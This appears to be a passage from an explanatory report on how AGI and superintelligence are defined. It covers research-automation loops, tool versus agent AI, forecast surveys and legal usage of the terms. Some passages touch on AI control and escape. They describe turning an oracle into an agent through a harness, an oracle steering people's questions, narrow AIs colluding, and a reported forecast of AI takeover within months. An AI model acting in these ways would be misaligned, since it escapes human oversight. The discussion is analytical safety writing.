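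Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ as about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $c$ at 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. The condition therefore holds if $e$ is more than about 0.15. At that threshold, one more point would make research 15 per cent more productive, which would eventually make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which is worth roughly another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

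The best available estimate of $e$ is about 9 per cent per index point. Studies from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain, but Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between the studies and the survey, and a gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, $e$ was about 4 per cent.

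They conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet but seems to be strengthening. This conclusion depends heavily on the value of $r$. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence suggests that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet, but it doesn't justify confidence in that conclusion.

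#### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Even if that stage took no time, the other would still take 50 hours, so training could never become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

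Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it works quickly at first and then runs out of apples it can reach. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Thousands of additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

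The evidence on research skill is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. This suggests that AI models' judgement is improving too, though many people expected humans to keep their lead in it for longer. AI models also generally beat people at optimisation problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to solve, but they still failed most complex debugging problems.

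The paper distinguishes between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms. An AI could become superhuman at those skills, and at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, while making slow progress in law or nursing. It would then be a narrow superhuman system. AGI is therefore not necessary for a self-sustaining acceleration, and may not be enough to cause one.

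The narrow route could still end in superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover algorithms that let AI learn from very few examples while it works, which would allow its progress to spread to other fields. Nobody knows how likely that is. If it happened, AI might go from narrow to superintelligent with very little time as an ordinary AGI in between.

### Why an uneven system may never be at the human level

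Keep The Future Human doubts the common idea that human intelligence is a single level AI will reach as it improves, because people differ enormously in every kind of mental work and machines' abilities are so uneven.

Suppose an AI overtakes the best mathematicians in 2026 and the best contract lawyers in 2028, but doesn't learn a new job as well as an ordinary employee until 2031. Its average score might pass the human average in 2027, when it could already outperform every mathematician but still fail at tasks any office junior can do. If AGI means at least human ability at every mental task, this system becomes an AGI in 2031. By then it has been ahead of the best mathematicians for five years, so the first AGI might already be close to superintelligence, without an intelligence explosion. If AGI means human ability at most tasks, it arrives earlier, and superintelligence could come much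 later.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in only "virtually" all domains, so a system with one gap could meet it and still fail a definition of AGI that allows no gaps. In practice, a gap such as being unable to store new memories would damage the system's work in so many fields that it probably wouldn't meet either definition.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that there may be no definite "AGI moment". They expect the risks to rise steadily as particular abilities, such as persuasion and hacking, improve. Tracking these abilities separately seems more useful for safety testers than waiting for average ability to reach a threshold, since a system could become dangerous at hacking years before it could run a small office.

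### Superintelligence without autonomy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes four forms a superintelligence could take, all of which could be equally intelligent. In a city with bad traffic, an oracle would answer the mayor's questions about the traffic. A genie would carry out one order, such as clearing the ring road before a football match, and then wait for the next. A sovereign would have an open-ended mandate to keep traffic moving for years. A tool would be more like a route planner, which shows the options and leaves the decision to the driver.

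Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of a tool before Bostrom's book, and the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes him at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the result, while the agent takes the action. In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver into taking that route.

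If the steps are separable, a superintelligence needs no permitted autonomy. Capacity for autonomy is harder to separate from superintelligence, because running a two-year project is surely one of the domains that matter to people, and a superintelligence would have to be good at deciding what to do at each stage. An oracle that could always correctly answer "What should we do next?" would already have most of the skills it needed to act alone, and would need only a harness to carry out its answers.

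K. Eric Drexler's AI services model imagines a large collection of specialised services that, for example, translate documents, design circuits and write software, including software for new services. Together they could perform as wide a range of tasks as a superintelligence, although no single agent would pursue a long-term goal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he takes it for granted that worries about agents are important. His model shows that superhuman breadth doesn't require one unified machine, but somebody could still connect the services and give the whole collection a goal.

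#### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is the most detailed recent proposal for a very intelligent system that doesn't act. It combines a world model, which produces theories that explain what people have observed, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new solvent equally well. One puts the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent, the other at 41 per cent. Scientist AI should average them and report 21 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often leads a system to put all its confidence in one theory, and such a system might report 1 per cent. Scientist AI could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

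Bengio and colleagues say agency depends on intelligence (the ability to gain and use knowledge), affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear, so removing one would prevent most of it. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own, and its only action would be to report a probability.

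The proposal is still mostly a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods have worked only on small, specialised theories and that nobody has shown how to scale them up. They also describe how a user could turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and entering the results. They suggest using a second copy of the system to screen the questions and answers, but say that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and treaties.

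An oracle can also affect the world just by answering. In his summary of Bostrom's concerns, Branwen mentions that an oracle's replies might steer people towards easier questions. A tool's summary might leave out a serious drawback. People check advice less carefully the better it usually is, so a mayor who has followed a thousand good suggestions may approve the next one without reading it.

#### The pressure to build agents

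Branwen mainly argues that even if tools are possible, people will prefer agents because they want results rather than instructions for getting them. A human supervisor also limits how fast a system can work. If a trading program and its supervisor each take half a second to make a decision, making the program instantaneous would only double their speed. In chess contests where people played with computer assistance, the human contribution was valuable at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

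He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

This second argument is weaker as a case for autonomy. Many of Branwen's examples are actions inside a computation, such as concentrating on one part of an image or choosing the next training example. A system can do all of this and still need a person's approval before it sends an email. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Because of those consequences, ExxonMobil's system for field engineers is only allowed to give advice, and a more intelligent agent would have to be very reliable before the company could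 relax that rule.

The economic argument is much stronger. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the laboratories are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, and the number of agents now on sale supports this. An agent can also arise without anyone setting out to build one. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A hospital that asks how to watch 400 patients overnight with three nurses could easily get such a plan.

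Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to build them to remain. Most companies that could build a superintelligence will therefore have good commercial reasons to make it autonomous, so the two properties are likely to be correlated. A law or treaty could weaken that correlation, but a superintelligence would still be able to plan.

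### How much independence a personal assistant needs

An assistant that only gives advice needs no independence. But if it is supposed to act for its user, she can't approve every step. Suppose she gets 60 messages a day and needs a minute to answer each. If she spends half a minute checking each of the assistant's drafts, she saves 30 minutes. If she checks only one draft in ten and the assistant sends the rest on its own, she saves 57. Sometimes the assistant can't ask her, for instance when an airline cancels her flight at three in the morning and only one seat is left on the next.

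As a simple rule, the assistant should ask whenever the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption takes attention worth 50 cents to her. If the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of buying the wrong flour and wasting three dollars, the expected cost is 30 cents, so it should buy the flour without asking. If it has a 5 per cent chance of booking a $600 flight for the wrong day, the expected cost is $30, so it should ask.

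If the assistant knows the user's plans so well that its chance of choosing the wrong day falls to 1 in 2,000, the expected cost of booking is also 30 cents, and it can book without asking. An assistant that knows its user better can justify asking her less, so personal intelligence and autonomy are likely to grow together. But the rule works only if the assistant can estimate its chance of error, and current models often miss changes in what a user wants. A spending limit is a sensible precaution because it caps the loss even when the estimate is wrong.

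The rule also assumes that the assistant is working for her, and not for an airline that pays the assistant's maker a commission. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, another chapter of Aguirre's essay, proposes giving assistants a fiduciary duty to put the user's interests above the provider's, as a lawyer must do for a client. It also proposes limiting what assistants can do according to the risk. The duty should come first, because an assistant should have to show that it works for the user before it gets a bank login.

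### Aguirre's three overlapping properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, bases a proposal about what to build on the separation of these properties. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth) and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Full AGI would match or exceed the best people in all three, and he thinks this combination would let machines replace people entirely. His bar for AGI is therefore much higher than most, and close to what other writers call superintelligence.

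Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine autonomy, breadth and high intelligence, and companies to build what he calls Tool AI instead. Tool AI can have a high degree of any one of these properties, or of two with more care. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither broad nor very able, a small language model is broad but neither autonomous nor very able, and AlphaGo is extremely able but narrow and easy to control. A passive oracle would combine breadth with intelligence. He would support the limits with caps on computing power and strict liability for developers who combine all three.

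The proposal has an advantage over a ban on "AGI" or "superintelligence" alone because it identifies which properties a system can do without. A hospital could have a system that knows more medicine than any doctor, as long as doctors make the decisions. Keep The Future Human acknowledges as a real drawback that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that waiting for benefits is better than risking a catastrophe that people can't undo.

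One objection is that "high" has no numerical threshold. A developer could build a system that was nearly superhuman, covered nearly every field and asked a person for approval once a week. That system might fall just outside the forbidden overlap and still be more dangerous than one that barely fell inside it.

A more serious objection is that autonomy is much easier to add than the other two properties. Making a narrow system broad may take years of research, while turning an oracle into an agent may take only a new harness, which anyone can add if the maker has published the trained model. Keep The Future Human addresses the problem of published models by proposing strong restrictions on releasing powerful ones. The proposal then depends more on controlling who can modify a system than on how many of the properties the system has when it leaves the laboratory.

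The parts of a system may also be safer than the whole. *Keep The Future Human* would let people combine components into a broad, highly capable system, provided they kept strict control of it. But ExxonMobil's data system could do more than any of the agents in it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AIs could collude. An inspector would have to assess the combined system, including connections its users added later.

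A system with only two of the properties can also do great harm. An autonomous system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be narrow, but it could shut down hospitals and power stations. Aguirre himself says that two-property systems carry higher risks and need major efforts to manage. His diagram is best read as a warning about one especially dangerous combination, not as a claim that everything outside it is safe.

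The diagram doesn't include personal intelligence, although one person's assistant could easily have all three of the properties it does include. The agents that Zuckerberg promises would have all three if their abilities exceeded people's. Being loyal to one person wouldn't take an agent out of the overlap, and a loyal agent would greatly help a user who wanted to do harm.

### Four systems compared

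The entries in this table are illustrative judgements, not measurements. The assistant is an invented product, and the oracle in the last row is hypothetical.

| System | Breadth | Ability compared with people | Fit to one user | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Better than everyone at chess | None | Chooses its own moves after a person starts the game |
| GPT-6 Astra in a coding harness | Most work done in text or on a screen | Solves some problems no mathematician had solved, but is unreliable at some office tasks | Little, unless the user supplies notes or files | High capacity on some long tasks; the operator decides when it must ask |
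| A family's personal assistant | Messages, appointments and shopping | About as good as a good secretary | High | May spend up to 50 dollars without asking |
| Question-answering superintelligence | Virtually every field | Far better than everyone | None | Very high capacity, but no permission to do anything except answer |

No two systems in the table have the same ratings, and none rates high on all four properties. Ranking them by how "advanced" they are would hide most of what a buyer or regulator needs to know. The third system might be more useful to the family than the fourth, which could cure diseases but wouldn't know about the younger child's nut allergy.

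Some entries would also be much easier to change than others. Nobody knows how to adjust a chess engine to make it good at everything. Deleting the assistant's memory would take a few seconds and remove most of its fit to the family without changing its general ability. A new harness could turn the superintelligence into an agent, changing only the last column of its row.

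## What happens to forecasts when the terms are merged

If breadth, superhuman ability and autonomy can arrive in different years, a date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster specifies which of them it covers. Forecasts published in 2026 for when machines will match or outdo people range from the end of that year to 2098. Some of this range reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different things and were asked in different ways.

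### One survey, two dates

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything, using two versions of the question. In one, researchers estimate the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, they estimate the date of the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts tells them to ignore work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what will be feasible, not what will be adopted.

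*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues, and 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. For each question about timing, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

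| Survey round | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The 2042 date therefore reflects opinions that are almost two years old and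 come largely from outside those companies.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for all tasks moved 19 years closer. In the 2024 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks gave a date 56 years later, a difference about three times as large as the shift over eight years of AI progress.

### What could explain the gap

The two questions describe nearly the same machines. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. The vagueness of "AGI" can't explain the gap, since neither question depends on the term. It's also unlikely that one question went to a more optimistic group, because Grace and colleagues generally assigned different versions of a question to respondents at random.

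They suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Other answers in the survey make this unlikely to be the main cause. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers) and the sciences (77). Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years.

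The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the task questions came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation questions began with truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. These examples may have affected the answers, because someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will think of many ways a machine could fail, whereas "every task" is abstract. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when hospitals would actually replace their surgeons.

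The wording of the question had a large effect even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Half the respondents named the years in which HLMI would become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The other half gave its probability after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 69-year gap is therefore a poor measure of how long researchers expect to wait between the two events, and better evidence that a single date from such a survey can change easily with how the question is asked.

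*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) isolated the effect of the threshold better by asking the same people about several levels of automation. It surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be able to automate 60 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do within 10 years. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. If AGI means automating "most" paid tasks, these answers put it around 2028, and if it means automating nearly all of them, around 2068. The two dates are consistent, since the last few tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

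An easier milestone doesn't always get an earlier forecast when different people answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do "almost all" economically relevant tasks. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2060. The paper gives the equivalent date as 2058 for the 2016 survey, which had asked about every task. The 2019 respondents may have expected slightly slower progress, or they may not have paid much attention to "almost".

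Readers usually see only one of the two dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the dates for tasks have been far more widely reported than the much later ones for occupations. It proposes combining both into a single estimate, partly to make selective quotation harder. That would improve headlines, but it would also hide the gap between the two dates, which is the survey's most interesting result. Printing both dates, each next to its question, seems better.

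Forecasts for HLMI also differ from forecasts for superintelligence. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. Anyone who rewrites "HLMI by 2047" as "superintelligence by 2047" attributes to these researchers a forecast that most of them would reject.

### Two definitions on one forecasting site

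Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, avoids some of this vagueness by attaching a test to each question. It has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which people could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Includes mathematics from the SAT, the American college admissions test | Includes question-answering tasks |
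| Practical ability | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | General robotic abilities, including assembling a model |
| Form | One unified system that can explain its work | One unified system that can explain its work |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Metaculus uses "unified" to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each specialised for one of the tests. The stronger question, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, also requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with it and with people, and ask questions designed to expose the machine.

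The medians are just over four years apart. The robot requirement could account for much of that difference, because a model that runs only on a computer can't assemble anything. A forecaster who expects office work to change quickly and robots to improve slowly should therefore give two quite different dates.

The date for the weaker question is also hard to interpret, because a system that can prove theorems doesn't count until someone shows that it can do the other tasks too, including the Atari game. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was November 2027 and forecasters put a quarter of the probability before mid-December 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved nine months later, although AI had improved a great deal since then. Perhaps forecasters doubted that anyone would bother to run the full test soon.

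People disagree about how demanding the stronger criteria are. The software designer Andy Matuschak, who quotes both sets in his notes, thinks the stronger one describes a weak superintelligence. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small prediction market, put a 76 per cent chance on the criteria being too weak, so that a system could meet them without being general enough to count as an AGI. Even when precise criteria let everyone agree on whether a system has passed, people can still disagree about whether passing makes it an AGI.

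### How a median of 2050 becomes a 40 per cent chance

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. To count as AGI, a system must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

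A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the assumption. Half of the 80 per cent falls by 2050, so the chance by that year is roughly:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The experts' answers imply that AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The chance reaches 50 per cent in a later year, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50.

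The 40 per cent is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median expert's own forecast. Suppose a panel has three experts.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Second expert | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third expert | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The medians in the first two columns multiply to 40 per cent, but the median of the experts' own forecasts is 25 per cent. To avoid the problem, the institute would have to calculate each panelist's chance separately and then take the median.

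The question is also about what the panel will conclude. An expert might expect AGI in 2048 but think that most colleagues won't accept it until 2052. Confusing an event with the panel's judgment of it can matter more in other questions from the same panel. After a reader's criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had presented a panel result as an ordinary probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. That isn't a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain of that share would also be certain that most panelists would choose something else.

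### Two forecasters who agree about everything except AGI

Suppose Ruth and Victor have the same expectations about what AI will be able to do.

| What both expect | Year |
|---|---|
| AI writes and tests software better than nearly all programmers | 2027 |
| AI matches the median professional at most desk work | 2029 |
| AI beats nine in ten professionals at every kind of desk work | 2035 |
| Machines do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2041 |

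Ruth calls a system an AGI when it matches the median professional at most desk work, so she predicts AGI in 2029. Victor uses the definition of HLMI for AGI and predicts 2041. They agree about everything in the table, but a newspaper could easily present them as an optimist and a sceptic.

Merging the definitions can also hide a real disagreement. Irene uses Ruth's definition but doesn't expect AI to match the median professional until 2041. Victor and Irene seem to agree because both say "AGI in 2041", but they disagree by 12 years about when ordinary desk work will change.

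A college that teaches bookkeeping, planning around the headline of Victor's forecast in 2026, might conclude that it has 15 years to rethink the course, even though Victor expects AI to match the median bookkeeper in about three years.

### Altman's claim about the end of 2026

Sam Altman predicted in an interview with TIME that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). The article explains AGI with the definition in OpenAI's charter, but Altman's prediction relies on his own judgement of what counts as AGI. He described the ability to "invent new things" as especially close to what he means by the term, and expected GPT-6 Astra to be OpenAI's first model to do so in a significant way.

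Altman's prediction may already be true by the standard of invention, since Astra's solutions to previously open Erdős problems are new mathematics. The solutions are very weak evidence that it is true by the charter's standard, because most paid work isn't proving theorems. The prediction also depends on whether Altman himself considers a system AGI, so no outsider could show that it had failed.

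Infobae adds that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, thinks the company is about 80 per cent of the way to AGI. His figure is an internal estimate of progress and is unrelated to the panel's 80 per cent, which is a probability. A company could be 80 per cent of the way to AGI and still have almost no chance of reaching it.

The qualification disappeared as the claim spread. In September, Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) said that Altman "says his company will reach AGI by the end of the year". It describes AGI as a system that can learn, solve problems and generally operate much like a person or better, with the same flexibility. Readers would naturally conclude that Altman had promised such a machine by December.

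Altman has given different dates for related ideas. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there weren't extraordinarily capable models that do things people can't. Fortune (2025) presented this as a prediction of when AI would surpass human intelligence, but that is a much stronger claim, since chess engines have long done some things that people can't. In July 2026 he said that the "singularity" had already arrived, a term that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. If all three statements were about the same property, they would imply that AI surpassed people several months before it matched them.

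The table puts the main dates next to what they refer to.

| Source | Date | What has to exist | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, in Infobae | End of 2026 | A system that he considers AGI | A prediction without a probability |
| Metaculus, weaker question | August 2028 | A system that passes a short list of tests | Median |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2032 | A system that passes harder tests, including robotics | Median |
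| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 2042 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional at every mainly non-physical job | Median, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 2098 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance |

### Disagreements that remain when the terms are fixed

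The definitions can't explain the order of all these dates. HLMI requires machines to do every task, while the institute's definition of AGI leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. HLMI should therefore be harder to achieve, but its date in the table is eight years earlier. Without the condition about 2100, the institute's median would be later than 2050 and the gap would be wider. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, but the two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

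The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes such disagreements easier to see by forecasting a separate date for each milestone. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The definition doesn't require skill in medicine, law or housework, so a date for an automated coder isn't a date for AGI.

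The forecasting company FutureSearch worked on the timelines for *AI 2027* but disagreed with its partners about when a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) sets out its position. According to a later FutureSearch article, copied on Longterm Wiki, the company expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. They were forecasting the same milestone for the same project, so their disagreement was about pace.

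In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds with a forecast for one of the group's milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and development. He puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 at less than 50 per cent, "but not so far under". Assuming nobody acts to slow progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

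Mowshowitz warns that "different people are talking about different things", but he also calls an AI that can automate AI research a superintelligence. It might not be one by Bostrom's definition, because it could still be poor at diplomacy or nursing. A reader who remembers only Mowshowitz's "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027 will think he is forecasting a much broader machine.

Comparing different kinds of date also causes confusion. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared its old modal dates with its new medians. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50 per cent. If a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent each to 2029 and 2030, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030.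 A newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay, even if the forecaster hadn't changed her mind.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark without human help. The benchmark includes only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Two successes in 68 attempts don't make the ability reliable, but 22 years now looks far too long. The same researchers' date for HLMI may not be equally wrong, because mathematical results are unusually easy to check and HLMI also includes physical work.

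Naam draws the opposite lesson from how AI companies use their own agents. He compares the length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time with the lengths predicted by *AI 2027* and by extrapolating METR's time horizons. He finds that the actual length grew much more slowly than either prediction from June to October 2026. The difference between test problems and office work could explain a steady gap, but a widening gap is evidence about the pace of progress. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, however.

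That autumn, by contrast, many people shortened their timelines in response to METR's report from inside Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. He writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, but also that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

Naam and the people who reacted to METR's report were looking mainly at different companies. He uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic published success rates for the same lengths of task over the same months, forecasters could at least check whether it had the same slow growth he found at OpenAI.

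## What happens to laws and contracts when the terms are merged

A mistake in a legal definition is harder to correct than a misunderstood forecast, because the definition determines who needs a licence, who owes money to whom and, under one American bill, who could go to prison. In 2025 and 2026, politicians, campaigners and companies used "superintelligence" or "AGI" with very different meanings in an executive order, several bills, a public statement and one of the largest contracts in the industry.

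### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It can't change statutes, and agencies don't have to revise old regulations or contracts.

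The order's stated reason is that today's frontier systems far exceed what the founders of the field imagined and do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. According to MeriTalk, Trump's own explanation was that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful". Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, instead presents the new name as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI when 71 per cent of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

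Section 3 of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), gives "artificial intelligence". The statute covers any machine-based system that, for goals people have set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A modern spam filter is therefore a Super Intelligence under the order, because it predicts which messages are junk and moves them to keep its owner's inbox clean. According to the notes that CounselStack reproduces, an order of January 2025 used the same statute to define "AI", so the new order changed only the category's name. The reasons in section 1 apply only to the most capable systems in that category.

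Calling a spam filter superintelligent does no direct harm, but it leaves the government without a word for the systems that section 1 describes. If a department reports that it runs 40 SI systems, readers can't tell whether it has 40 spam filters or 40 agents that can break into computers. "AI" was just as broad, but it didn't imply that the systems were better than people.

The new name caused confusion even before Trump signed the order. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he announced "super intelligence" as his new name for AI. He also said that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The next day Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and complained that Trump wanted to encourage it. If Trump used the word to mean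 AI throughout the speech, he was promising to support AI in general, while Casar was talking about machines too powerful for people to control.

*Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), published the day before the order, argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails legal frameworks. Sinha borrows the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's description of "intelligence" as a suitcase word, into which people pack reasoning, perception, learning, planning and other largely unrelated processes. Adding "super" doesn't specify which of them a system is good at. Sinha makes the same complaint about industry leaders who warn of superintelligent machines escaping. The criticism of the vocabulary seems right in both cases, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A law could avoid the problem by listing the specific abilities it covers.

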